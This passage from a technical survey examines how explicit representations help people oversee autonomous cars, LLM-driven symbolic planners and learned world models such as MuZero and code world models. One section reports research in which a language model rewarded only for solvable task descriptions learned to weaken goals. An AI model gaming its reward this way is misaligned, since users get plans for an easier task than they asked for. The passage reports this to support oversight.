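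According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber gave investigators a summary of the data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor readings and the car's movements. Investigators used these to build the timeline. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber reported that this version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also contained other changes, so the rerun does not isolate the effect of keeping the positions.

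The timeline explains the failure because the labels fed into rules that people had written, so anyone who knows the rules can work out why "other" led to "stationary". A similar timeline from a Waymo car would explain less, because of the side channel.

The Tempe crash also supports Tesla's and Dolgov's complaint about hand-picked variables. The labels helped cause the failure, because the system forced an ambiguous object into one of four categories and started afresh each time the category changed. A network with a learned representation of the object might have retained the evidence that something was crossing the road, though investigators would have found it harder to explain any mistake.

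### A false impact type in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical causes, found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman and the other car before the first collision, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The robotaxi then hit her with its front, but its software classified the collision as a side impact. The robotaxi therefore tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

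A second value, the robotaxi's estimated location, was also wrong. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) recounts that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not register this because of the location error. If both values had been correct, there would have been no reason to pull over. The false readings were dangerous because the explicit model strongly influenced the car's behaviour.

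The readable values at least helped to locate the fault. In a recall notice quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise attributed the unwanted manoeuvre to the "Collision Detection Subsystem". The recall covered 950 vehicles. If a single network had mapped sensor data to steering, engineers might have had no separate component to name.

But the object list omitted the person under the car. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs until the car stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Someone with only this list would have concluded that nobody was there, so Exponent's account also depended on the camera recordings. The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was a big enough deal to fix the cars* notes that the car stopped because her body caused a wheel-speed fault, and that the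 software had not recognised a person.

Regulators also depend on the company to share such records. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because, it said, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the next morning. Exponent worked for Cruise, and the public version of its 86-page analysis is redacted. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, still found enough detail in it and a companion legal report to reconstruct the events and draw safety lessons beyond the reports' own conclusions. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm that wrote the legal report had both Cruise and General Motors as clients.

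### Video and a wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB has published less about the software in two Waymo incidents from January 2026 than it did for Tempe. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the first. An empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

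The question is in effect a readable variable with two possible values, and the human assistant intervened by answering it. The car had been behaving correctly until the assistant, unlike the simulated experts in tests of concept models, supplied a false value. The car then responded to that value as designed.

Texas law requires drivers to remain stopped in this situation, and Waymo says its validation layer checks paths against traffic law. The preliminary report does not mention the layer. The layer may have lacked a suitable rule, or a rule it had may have used the assistant's answer.

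On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing a software fix for how its vehicles behave around school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles a year later. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix, according to its filing, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The total number of incidents is hidden in the public filing. The review is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

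A record of the written-out scene would help NHTSA sort these incidents by cause. The software may have missed a bus, misread its signals, or read them correctly and proposed to pass anyway. Each fault would need a different repair, and video from the bus cannot show which one occurred. In Austin, the recorded question at least shows that the software had identified a possible school bus with active signals.

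The other January case is a collision in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) relies on video from a school camera and the car. A nine-year-old ran into the road between two stopped vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and hit her, causing minor injuries. The published account omits when the software first detected the child or predicted that she would enter the lane. At that speed, a car travels about 0.76 m in a tenth of a second, so a small delay could turn a near miss into a collision.

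Both investigations remain open. Waymo is a party to them and may have given the NTSB internal records that are not yet public. An object log could show when the car first detected the child, as one did in Tempe. To find out what made the car brake when it did, investigators would also need Waymo to rerun the recorded drive with the child removed from the sensor data.

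## Language models that hand planning to a symbolic planner

A symbolic planner takes in only written facts and rules, whereas the driving planners also receive learned vectors. These facts and rules completely determine which plans count as correct. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the facts and rules, so an overseer needs to know whether they match what the user asked for.

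### Facts, actions and search

A symbolic planner represents a situation, or state, as a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action, and effects, which are facts that the action adds or removes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds.

Most planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file contains the rules for a class of tasks, and the problem file contains the objects, starting facts and goal of one task.

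Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, use an example with three blocks. A red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them on the table, and the user wants the red and blue blocks to swap places. A robot arm can hold one block at a time. The problem file could look like this:

```
(:objects red blue yellow)
(:init (on red blue) (on-table blue) (on-table yellow)
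       (clear red) (clear yellow) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on blue red) (on-table red)))
```

"Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. The domain file defines four actions: unstack, put-down, pick-up and stack. The first of them takes block x off block y:

```
(:action unstack
 :parameters (?x ?y)
 :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty))
 :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y) (not (on ?x ?y))
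              (not (clear ?x)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

At the start, the arm can only unstack the red block or pick up the yellow one. It cannot pick up the blue block, because "clear blue" is not on the list of facts. The shortest plan has four actions:

| Action | Facts removed | Facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack red from blue | on red blue, clear red, arm-empty | holding red, clear blue |
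| Put down red | holding red | on-table red, clear red, arm-empty |
| Pick up blue | on-table blue, clear blue, arm-empty | holding blue |
| Stack blue on red | holding blue, clear red | on blue red, clear blue, arm-empty |

Three blocks and an arm can be in only 22 states, so a program can try them all. Larger tasks have far too many states for that, so planners estimate how far each state is from the goal to decide which ones to explore first. If a planner explores every reachable state and finds none that meets the goal, it has proved that no plan exists.

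### Two ways to divide the work

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, used a language model as a translator. Their system works in five steps:

1. An expert writes the domain file once for each class of tasks.
2. A user describes a particular task in ordinary language.
3. The language model receives this description, along with one example of a description and its problem file, and writes the new problem file.
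4. A conventional planner reads both files and searches for a plan.
5. The language model puts the plan into ordinary language, or a robot carries it out.

The planner receives only the two files, so they form a bottleneck. The worked example in step 3 was essential. Without it, GPT-4 described a five-block task using a made-up fact, "empty", and left out that the bottom block was on the table.

Liu and colleagues tested LLM+P on seven classes of 20 tasks each. On average, it found a valid plan for 69% of the tasks, while GPT-4 planning alone, with an example to follow, found one for 17%. For tasks with blocks, the figures were 90% and 30%.

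Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, objected to using language models only as translators, because people can then pose only the kinds of problem that a planner accepts. They let the language model propose the plan and used explicit models as checkers:

1. The language model proposes a complete plan and converts it into the format that each checker needs.
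2. The checkers test the plan. For PDDL tasks, a program called VAL goes through the actions one by one, confirms that each action's preconditions hold, and confirms that the goal holds at the end. Other checkers can cover budgets or timing, and a language model can judge matters of style.
3. If a strict checker finds a fault, a controller collects the objections and sends them back to the language model, which proposes another plan.
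4. The loop ends when all the strict checkers accept a plan or the rounds run out.

With VAL as the checker, this loop solved 82% of blocks tasks within 15 rounds and 70% of logistics tasks. GPT-4 alone had solved about a third of the blocks tasks. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, the loop solved only about 10%, because the language model rarely generated anything close to a valid plan.

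These results date from the GPT-4 period, but the two designs still differ in what a failure means. If the planner in LLM+P completes its search without finding a plan, none exists for the problem as described, whereas LLM-Modulo can run out of rounds even when there is a good plan that the language model never proposed.

### Valid plans for a misstated task

Suppose the language model leaves "on-table red" out of the goal in the three-block task. The planner may then stack red on yellow and blue on red, which also takes four actions. VAL accepts this plan because it satisfies the written goal, but the user, who wanted two blocks to swap places, gets a tower of three. The planner and the checker both worked correctly on a mistranslated goal, just as a valid logical derivation can start from a wrongly grounded symbol.

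Translation errors are easier to notice when they make planning impossible. Most of LLM+P's failures came from misstated problem files, such as one that left out the connections between floor tiles and so had no valid plan. An omission that makes a task easier is more dangerous because the user still receives a plan.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between an acceptable description and a faithful one. The system accepted a problem file if it followed the domain's rules, a planner could solve it, VAL confirmed the plan, and a language model acting as critic found no mismatch with the request. If a file failed, the system received the objections and could try up to two more times. The researchers then compared the final files with reference files that the system had not been given. The ranges in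 the table cover runs with and without a worked example.

| Tasks | Model | Accepted | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, grippers and floor tiles | GPT-5.5 | 98–100% | 93–100% |
| Blocks, grippers and floor tiles | Opus 4.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Tasks with durations or quantities | GPT-5.5 | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Tasks with durations or quantities | Opus 4.7 | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The simple tasks are nearly solved. The low figures for the others overstate the problem because they come from a stricter test. For the simple tasks, a program could test whether two files had the same meaning. For the rest, it could only test whether they contained the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to minimise, and two good descriptions may differ in these. In one run on the simple tasks, the stricter test rejected 23% of Opus 4.7's files even though all of them had the right meaning. It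 rejected at least 75% on the harder tasks, so real errors probably account for part of the difference. Typical faults included missing starting quantities and a missing or incorrect quantity to minimise. VAL would pass a delivery plan that minimises time even if the user had asked for the least fuel.

In scheduling tasks, some steps can run in parallel and others must wait. Language models also wrote PDDL files for these tasks that looked sound but weren't. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) reports that models translating the tasks directly into PDDL got 99% of the actions right but only 10% of the dependencies between them and 1% of the goals. Only 0.1% of the resulting plans were correct. This rose to 79.3% when the system first wrote out the structure of the task in plain language and then translated that into PDDL. PDDL could therefore express many of these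 tasks, and the main obstacle was the direct translation.

Translating only the goal is easier. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best reached 96%, which still leaves one goal in 25 wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for testing a game but not for controlling a machine near people.

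#### Whether a language model can catch the errors

A second language model cannot yet reliably check the first one's work. Rosa and colleagues examined 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, the critic had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, as the critic, so a stronger one may do better. In *Text2World* (2025), a language model checking PDDL rules for errors of meaning was right 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

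Testers can check a language model's description of a task by running the resulting plan in a separate simulation with the correct rules. *PDDLCoder* (2026) does this instead of comparing descriptions, because several descriptions of the same task can be valid. A faulty description may still produce a plan that works, but Huang and colleagues, who also tested plans against correct rules, found no such case in 20 samples. The method suits benchmarks but not ordinary use, where the language model writes the description because nobody has a correct one.

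#### Rewarding the model for solvable descriptions

Developers can also train a language model by rewarding it whenever the planner finds a plan. This requires no human-written example files, but the model can earn the reward by describing an easier task than the one it was given. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that wrote both the rules and the problem. They counted a solved task as faithful only if the model's description also matched a reference.

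| Method | Solved | Solved and faithful | Unfaithful share of solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P, without training | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Reward for solving only | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Three roles | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Training only for solutions raised the number of solved tasks and slightly lowered the number of faithful descriptions. The most common fault was a weakened goal, which appeared in 38% of the unfaithful descriptions. This is the same loss of meaning that end-to-end training can cause in a concept bottleneck, even though the variables here are words in a formal language and the planner never changes.

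In the last row, the same model learns to write descriptions, to predict whether the planner will solve them, and to repair those that fail. The improvement is large but hard to explain, because none of the three roles receives any information about faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictions track correctness if solvable descriptions are nearly always correct, but that assumption fails in the second row. Their results for the version without the predicting role also seem to conflict. On blocks with scrambled names, it solves no tasks in one table, while 13% are solved and faithful in another.

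Repairs after training can have a similar effect. In one of Rosa and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4.1-mini, repairs raised the share of accepted files from 40% to 42%, while the share that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57%.

### Changing a fact or forbidding an action

An operator steers a symbolic planner by editing the files and running it again. Adding "on yellow blue" to the goal of the three-block task produces a plan of six actions. The first four actions stay the same, and in the last two the arm picks up yellow and stacks it on blue.

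The operator can forbid an action by adding a precondition. For example, put-down could require that a block not be marked "keep-off-table", and the starting facts could mark the red block that way. The arm can then reach only seven of the 22 states, none of which satisfies the goal, so the planner reports that no plan exists. If the operator drops the requirement that the red block end up on the table, the planner returns the route through the yellow block. The operator can therefore see the effect of the ban before the arm moves.

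A small change to a planning problem can greatly change the plan. In an example from *LexiCon* (2025), an agent needs four actions to reach a red ball. After a user adds the rule that a green door must stay locked, the shortest plan goes through two other doors and takes 14 actions.

The operator can check such an edit by comparing the old and new files to see exactly which lines changed. The operator can also run VAL on the old plan with the new files. For the red block, VAL would reject the plan at the second action and report which precondition failed. Testing a few other plans that the new rule should allow or forbid would show whether the rule is too broad or too narrow.

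Most users, however, would state the change in ordinary language, and a language model would have to make the edit. Huang and colleagues wrote 100 one-sentence constraints for each of two classes of tasks. One example is that whenever the arm moves the red block, it must move the yellow one next. Adding a constraint often halved the share of correct plans, and even the strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, lost about 30%. Some constraints require new kinds of fact. For instance, limiting the height of a stack requires a way to record height, which the original rules lack.

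Language models that planned directly, without PDDL, also did much worse with the constraints, but overall they produced more correct plans than models that translated into PDDL. An explicit planner therefore lets someone who can read the files make precise edits and check them, but it has not made systems better at following a new instruction in ordinary language.

### Frontier models without a planner

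Researchers originally added planners because language models planned badly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, later updated with 2026 models) shows that this reason has largely disappeared. The researchers generated 360 new tasks in eight classes from a planning competition and gave each language model the PDDL files, without any tools. For comparison, they gave three conventional planners 30 minutes per task. They used the validator VAL to check the language models' plans. In a second round, they replaced every name with a random string, so that words like "drive" or "truck" could no longer serve as hints.

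| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, best planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Renaming does not affect the planners, because they never use the meaning of a name. After renaming, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the eight classes from their structure alone, so memory of similar tasks may have helped there. In the other four classes, which it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before renaming.

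The language models also produced long valid plans, several with more than 200 actions and one, from GPT-5, with 1,729. The blocks tasks in an earlier standard benchmark needed at most 16 actions. Results varied by class of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches, where the best planner solved 31, but only 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, where the best planner solved 34.

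These tests started from correct PDDL files, so they did not measure how well the models interpret a request. They also covered only tasks where any valid plan was acceptable. Conventional planners remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

### Reasons to keep an explicit description

The simplest remaining argument for using a symbolic planner is that it needs much less hardware. The planners in the comparison ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and usually solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. A warehouse that plans thousands of similar deliveries a day has little reason to pay for that much hardware.

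A planner can also prove that a task is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave GPT-4o and three other older models ten impossible tasks, such as a delivery to a city that had no truck. The models recognised the impossibility in only 8.9% of attempts and usually proposed a plan anyway. Current models may do much better, but a user would still need a proof to rely on their answer. Even a proof applies only to the task as written, which may not match the real one, as LLM+P's disconnected floor tiles show.

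For an overseer, the PDDL description and the checker matter more than the planner's search. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved, and without the checker, VAL, a user could not have told a valid plan from an invalid one. Checking a plan takes one pass through its actions, however the system found it. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs that produce plans without a symbolic planner. The PDDL description was still useful, because the programs' plans provably obey its rules. These programs solved more competition tasks than conventional planners within the same limits on time and memory.

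A written description also makes a misunderstanding easier to find. A language model can misread "swap the red and blue blocks" whether it plans directly or translates the request into PDDL. With direct planning, the user sees only the finished plan and has to infer how the model interpreted the request, whereas a user who reads the PDDL can notice a missing goal fact before the plan is carried out. This advantage shrinks as the files grow. Corrêa and colleagues' largest blocks tasks had 477 blocks, and few readers would notice one missing fact in a list of that size.

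The goal is usually short, however. In Rosa and colleagues' tasks, the average goal had fewer than five facts, while the average starting state had between 13 and 23. People could therefore write and test the domain file once, take the starting facts from sensors or a database where possible, and have the user confirm only the goal. The user's check would catch weakened goals, the most common fault when Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model only for solvable descriptions.

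## Learned world models and world models written as code

The symbolic planners above need someone to write down what each action does. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent may have to learn this from experience by building a world model, which predicts how each action will change the situation. To choose a move, the agent predicts the result of each possible action, often several moves ahead, scores the results and takes the action that leads to the best one. Most of the systems below use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries dozens to thousands of lines of play before each move and concentrates on the promising ones.

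An agent can choose well even if its world model's predictions are false. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 and another gives 9. A model that predicts 100 and 0 still leads the agent to the better action, but anyone who relies on those predictions will be wrong about both rewards. Whether people can trust what they read in a world model therefore depends on what its developers require of it besides good choices.

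### MuZero's hidden state

MuZero, the game-playing program that Ought used as its example of an outcome-based system, has three networks. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe them as follows:

1. The representation network turns the current board or screen into a hidden state, a long list of numbers.
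2. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the reward and the next hidden state.
3. The prediction network takes any hidden state and outputs a probability for each next move and a value, which is the total future reward MuZero expects.

The tree search looks ahead by running the last two networks over and over. In training, the program feeds the actions from a recorded game through the dynamics network for five steps. At each step it compares the predictions with the reward that followed, a later estimate of the value and the moves that the search preferred:

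loss = reward error + value error + move error

No term in MuZero's training loss compares the hidden state with the real board, so the hidden state can represent anything that helps with these three predictions. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, a predecessor that had the rules of the game for its search, at Go, chess and shogi. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%, compared with 1,920% for the best earlier system.

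Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a theory of such models. It uses the Bellman update, which calculates the value of a state from one step of lookahead:

new value = expected (reward + γ × value of the next state)

Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every combination of a policy (a way of choosing actions) from a given set and a function that assigns values to states, also from a given set.

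Suppose a robot earns 1 point for a step across a room, and the next state is worth 5 points whether or not the robot knocks over a vase on the way. With γ = 0.9, the update is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 in both cases. A model that leaves out the vase is therefore value equivalent to one that includes it. Grimm regards this as an advantage, because a model of limited size can use all its capacity for things that affect the reward. But an overseer who cares about the vase may find no trace of it in the hidden state if the designers left it out of the reward.

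### Training for the decision alone

A value-equivalent model would still have to predict 10 and 9 in the first example. Decision-focused learning can drop even this requirement. It trains a predictor by the decisions its predictions lead to, usually by minimising regret, the difference between the best possible payoff and the payoff of the chosen action. The table compares three predictions for the actions whose true payoffs are 10 and 9.

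| Predicted payoffs | Squared error | Chosen action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 0 | First | 0 |
| 100 and 0 | 8,181 | First | 0 |
| 9.4 and 9.6 | 0.72 | Second | 1 |

The second row has zero regret and the third has the most. The second row's false predictions cause harm once the available actions change. If a third action is added that yields 50, and the model predicts this correctly, the agent still takes the first action for its predicted 100 and loses 40.

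A predictor that was always exactly right would have no error and no regret. Real predictors can't be right everywhere, and the survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) notes that minimising the prediction error does not in general minimise the decision error. *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2024) measured the conflict for investments, using a loss that combines the two:

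loss = α × decision loss + (1 − α) × squared error

As α increased, regret fell, so an investor would get better portfolios. But the squared error of the predicted returns grew exponentially, which made them less and less useful as forecasts.

A combined loss can limit the damage, much as the joint loss for a concept bottleneck penalises errors in the named variables. *Electricity Price Prediction for Energy Storage System Arbitrage* (2023) trains price forecasts for battery operators on both squared error and regret. In the two-action example, predicting 100 and 0 gives a mean squared error of about 4,090, so even a 1% weight on that term would add about 41 to the loss.

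*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) argues that accuracy and good decisions are not inherently opposed. It shows that the training signal from regret is the ordinary error signal minus the parts that do not affect the decision. This is efficient for making decisions, but training on regret alone therefore leaves some false readings uncorrected.

### What researchers found in the hidden state

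MuZero's hidden state is often more meaningful than its training requires. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) examined the hidden state in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. It largely matched the true state of the task, although some parts were stretched or compressed. This makes sense because the car's expected reward depends on both its position and its speed.

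MuZero's learned model is less reliable for actions the agent rarely takes. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The errors were close to zero for short sequences but grew with length, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They also tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

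They also ran a search that gave every move the same initial chance instead of favouring the moves the agent had learned to prefer. It used random play in place of the value network to isolate the effect of the model. This search failed completely on the spacecraft and Breakout tasks. MuZero's learned preferences therefore keep the search where the model is accurate, as well as saving time. An overseer lacks this protection when asking what would happen if the agent did something it normally avoids, which is often the most important question.

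### Adding a picture

Developers can also train the hidden state to reproduce what the agent sees. The Dreamer systems, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, do this and then train the agent entirely on sequences that the model predicts. A decoder network turns each hidden state into an image, so a person can choose actions, watch the predicted result as a video and compare it with what actually happens. Such videos can make mistakes obvious. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Diamond, a more recent image-based model, sometimes showed players walking through walls, even after training on almost 100 hours of play.

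Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder to MuZero and trained it together with the other networks. They used small-board Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. For positions like those in recent training, the decoder placed the stones correctly in the board games and drew most of the outlines correctly in the Atari games. For positions from the start of training, which no longer came up in play once the network was trained, it put stones in the wrong places and blurred or left out bricks in Breakout. The pictures also became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted, especially in the Atari games.

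In Gomoku, the search sometimes considered impossible positions, such as those with a stone placed on an occupied point or moves played after the game had ended. The decoded boards became blurry, but the predicted values still identified the winner accurately for about ten moves past the end.

A picture can also leave out the most important object, as the decoder often did with the ball in Breakout. An Atari image in this study has 96 × 96 = 9,216 pixels, so a ball that covers four of them makes up only 0.04% of the picture, and omitting it adds little to the training error. The agent may still have information about the ball, because it chooses moves from the hidden state and the decoder is a separate branch. The picture, like the boxes on a driving planner's display, plays no part in the decision. It also has no named variables for an operator to overwrite.

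The decoder seems to do little harm to performance. MuZero played better with it in Go, Gomoku and Ms. Pac-Man, and slightly worse in Breakout and Pong. In Go, Guei and colleagues varied how much weight training gave to reconstructing the picture, and whether it also aligned predicted states with real ones. The ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend, compared with a fixed 1,000 for MuZero without a decoder. These differences look like noise between training runs. According to He and colleagues, reconstruction may even help when data are scarce, because each image contains more information to learn from than a reward does. But it also makes the network use capacity on details that don't affect the task.

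### Programs instead of networks

A world model can also be an ordinary computer program that a language model writes. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) built an agent that writes a Python program to explain what it has observed so far. It needed less experience than standard reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that consult a language model as they act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the reduced computation to the agent running the finished program without calling the language model again.

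A program also applies the same rule every time, so a correct program does not accumulate errors the way a language model does when it predicts each step itself. If the model is wrong on 1% of steps, a prediction 100 steps ahead is entirely correct only about 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time, by a formula in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026).

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, applied the idea to ten board and card games, four of which they invented so that the language model could not have seen them before. Their system works in five steps:

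1. It records five games.
2. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules and the recordings, and writes a program that lists the legal moves, calculates the result of each move, and determines when the game ends and who has won.
3. Another program turns every recorded move into a test of whether the written program predicts the same result.
4. If a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and writes a repair. The system keeps several versions and tends to work on those that pass the most tests or have had the fewest repairs. It stops when one version passes every test or after 500 calls to Gemini.
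5. To play, the system runs a tree search with 1,000 simulations per move inside the program.

The search never consults the language model, so the program is a bottleneck. The table shows how the system did in the five games without hidden information, against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves and against the same search using the true rules. The system played each opponent 200 times, going first half the time. Gemini forfeited if it gave an illegal move or no usable answer.

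| Game | Wins against Gemini | Of these, by forfeit | Wins–losses against true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15–185 |
| Connect four | 200 | 3 | 97–103 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (195 draws) | 0 | 0–0 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | 125–75 |
| Modified chess | 200 | 189 | 67–60 |

The wins at connect four and larger tic-tac-toe are good evidence that searching in the program beat direct play. In backgammon and chess, Gemini mostly lost because it failed to give a legal move, and the players did not receive a list of legal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an old model, so the margins are weak evidence about current models.

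The backgammon result against an opponent using the true rules is more worrying. The system lost 185 of 200 games, even though its program predicted 99.93% of the test moves correctly. The paper nevertheless says that neither side clearly wins at any of the games it tested.

Hidden cards caused more trouble. For gin rummy, no version passed all the tests within 500 calls, and the program got only about 75% of new moves right. In some experiments, the recordings did not include the hidden cards even after the game. The tests could check only whether the program reproduced what the player saw, so a variable called "opponent's hand" could pass every test without matching the real cards. In one of the invented card games, the system played better under this restriction. The researchers suspect this was because it could use a simpler hidden state.

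#### Many small rules

A single program becomes hard to write for a complicated game. PoE-World therefore asks a language model for many short programs, each of which covers one regularity, such as a player dying on contact with a skull. It turns each program's prediction into probabilities and combines them:

probability of an outcome ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

Each p is the probability that one rule gives to the outcome, and each θ is that rule's learned weight. Suppose a rule with a weight of 1 gives an 80% chance that the player moves left and a 20% chance that the player stands still, while a rule with a weight of 0.5 gives the reverse. The combined odds of moving left are 4 × (1/4)^0.5 = 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Training adjusts the weights to fit the recorded play and deletes rules whose weights become very small.

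Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that many learning agents never earn any. After a demonstration of under a minute, PoE-World's agent collected the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, for 100 points. WorldCoder and a language model that chose its own moves scored zero. In Pong, PoE-World lost by about 12 points, WorldCoder by 17 and the language model by 20. A standard learning agent won by 17 points, but only after 20 million steps of practice.

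PoE-World relies on a separate program to detect the objects on the screen, and the researchers had to correct that program by hand for each game. The rules may therefore be accurate while the detected objects are wrong, as with the logical rules when a pedestrian was mistaken for a red light.

### When every test passes and the program is wrong

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) explains how a program can pass all its tests and still play badly. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak to a small board game that gives the win to the player with more material if the game reaches its maximum number of moves. This rule decided 2.5% of games with random moves but about half of the games between competent players. Language models wrote programs without the rule because their instructions did not mention it. Such a program could pass every test on random games and predict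 at least 98% of the states correctly during a competent search. Aguilar Martín measured the harm using a hand-altered program that played equivalently to one without the rule. It won 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for a correct program.

He summarises the risk in a formula:

expected harm = loss in play × (1 − r)ᴺ

If a missing rule matters in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N games all fail to reveal it is (1 − r)^N. For the tiebreak, r is 2.5%, so the chance of missing it is 88% with five random games and 8% with 100. An overseer can use the formula to decide how many tests to run, but must first guess how rarely a missing rule might matter. A similar missing rule might explain the backgammon losses, although Lehrach and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

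Adding examples of the rule in action did not repair the programs, because the language models translated the rules they were given without inferring the missing one. Completing the instructions worked better. Changing the tests can also help. In a second game built to show the problem, a faulty program passed 2,000 random games but failed when a competent player's game replaced one of the random ones.

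MuZero learns its model from its own games, so the model is accurate in the positions the agent usually reaches and poor elsewhere. A model written as code and tested on random games may have the opposite weakness and be wrong in the positions that skilled players seek out. Tests of either kind of model should include both familiar and unusual play.

### Agents that write and revise their own model

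In 2026, researchers began giving coding agents control of the whole process. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a single program as its theory of an environment, checks it against everything it has observed, and uses it to plan and to choose experiments. Much of this work uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had an agent write a Python model of each game, test it against past observations, and keep simplifying the code. A plan executor carried out each plan one action at a time and stopped as soon as the screen differed from the prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58% on a measure of how efficiently it played compared with humans. With GPT-5.4, it completed eight and scored 41%.

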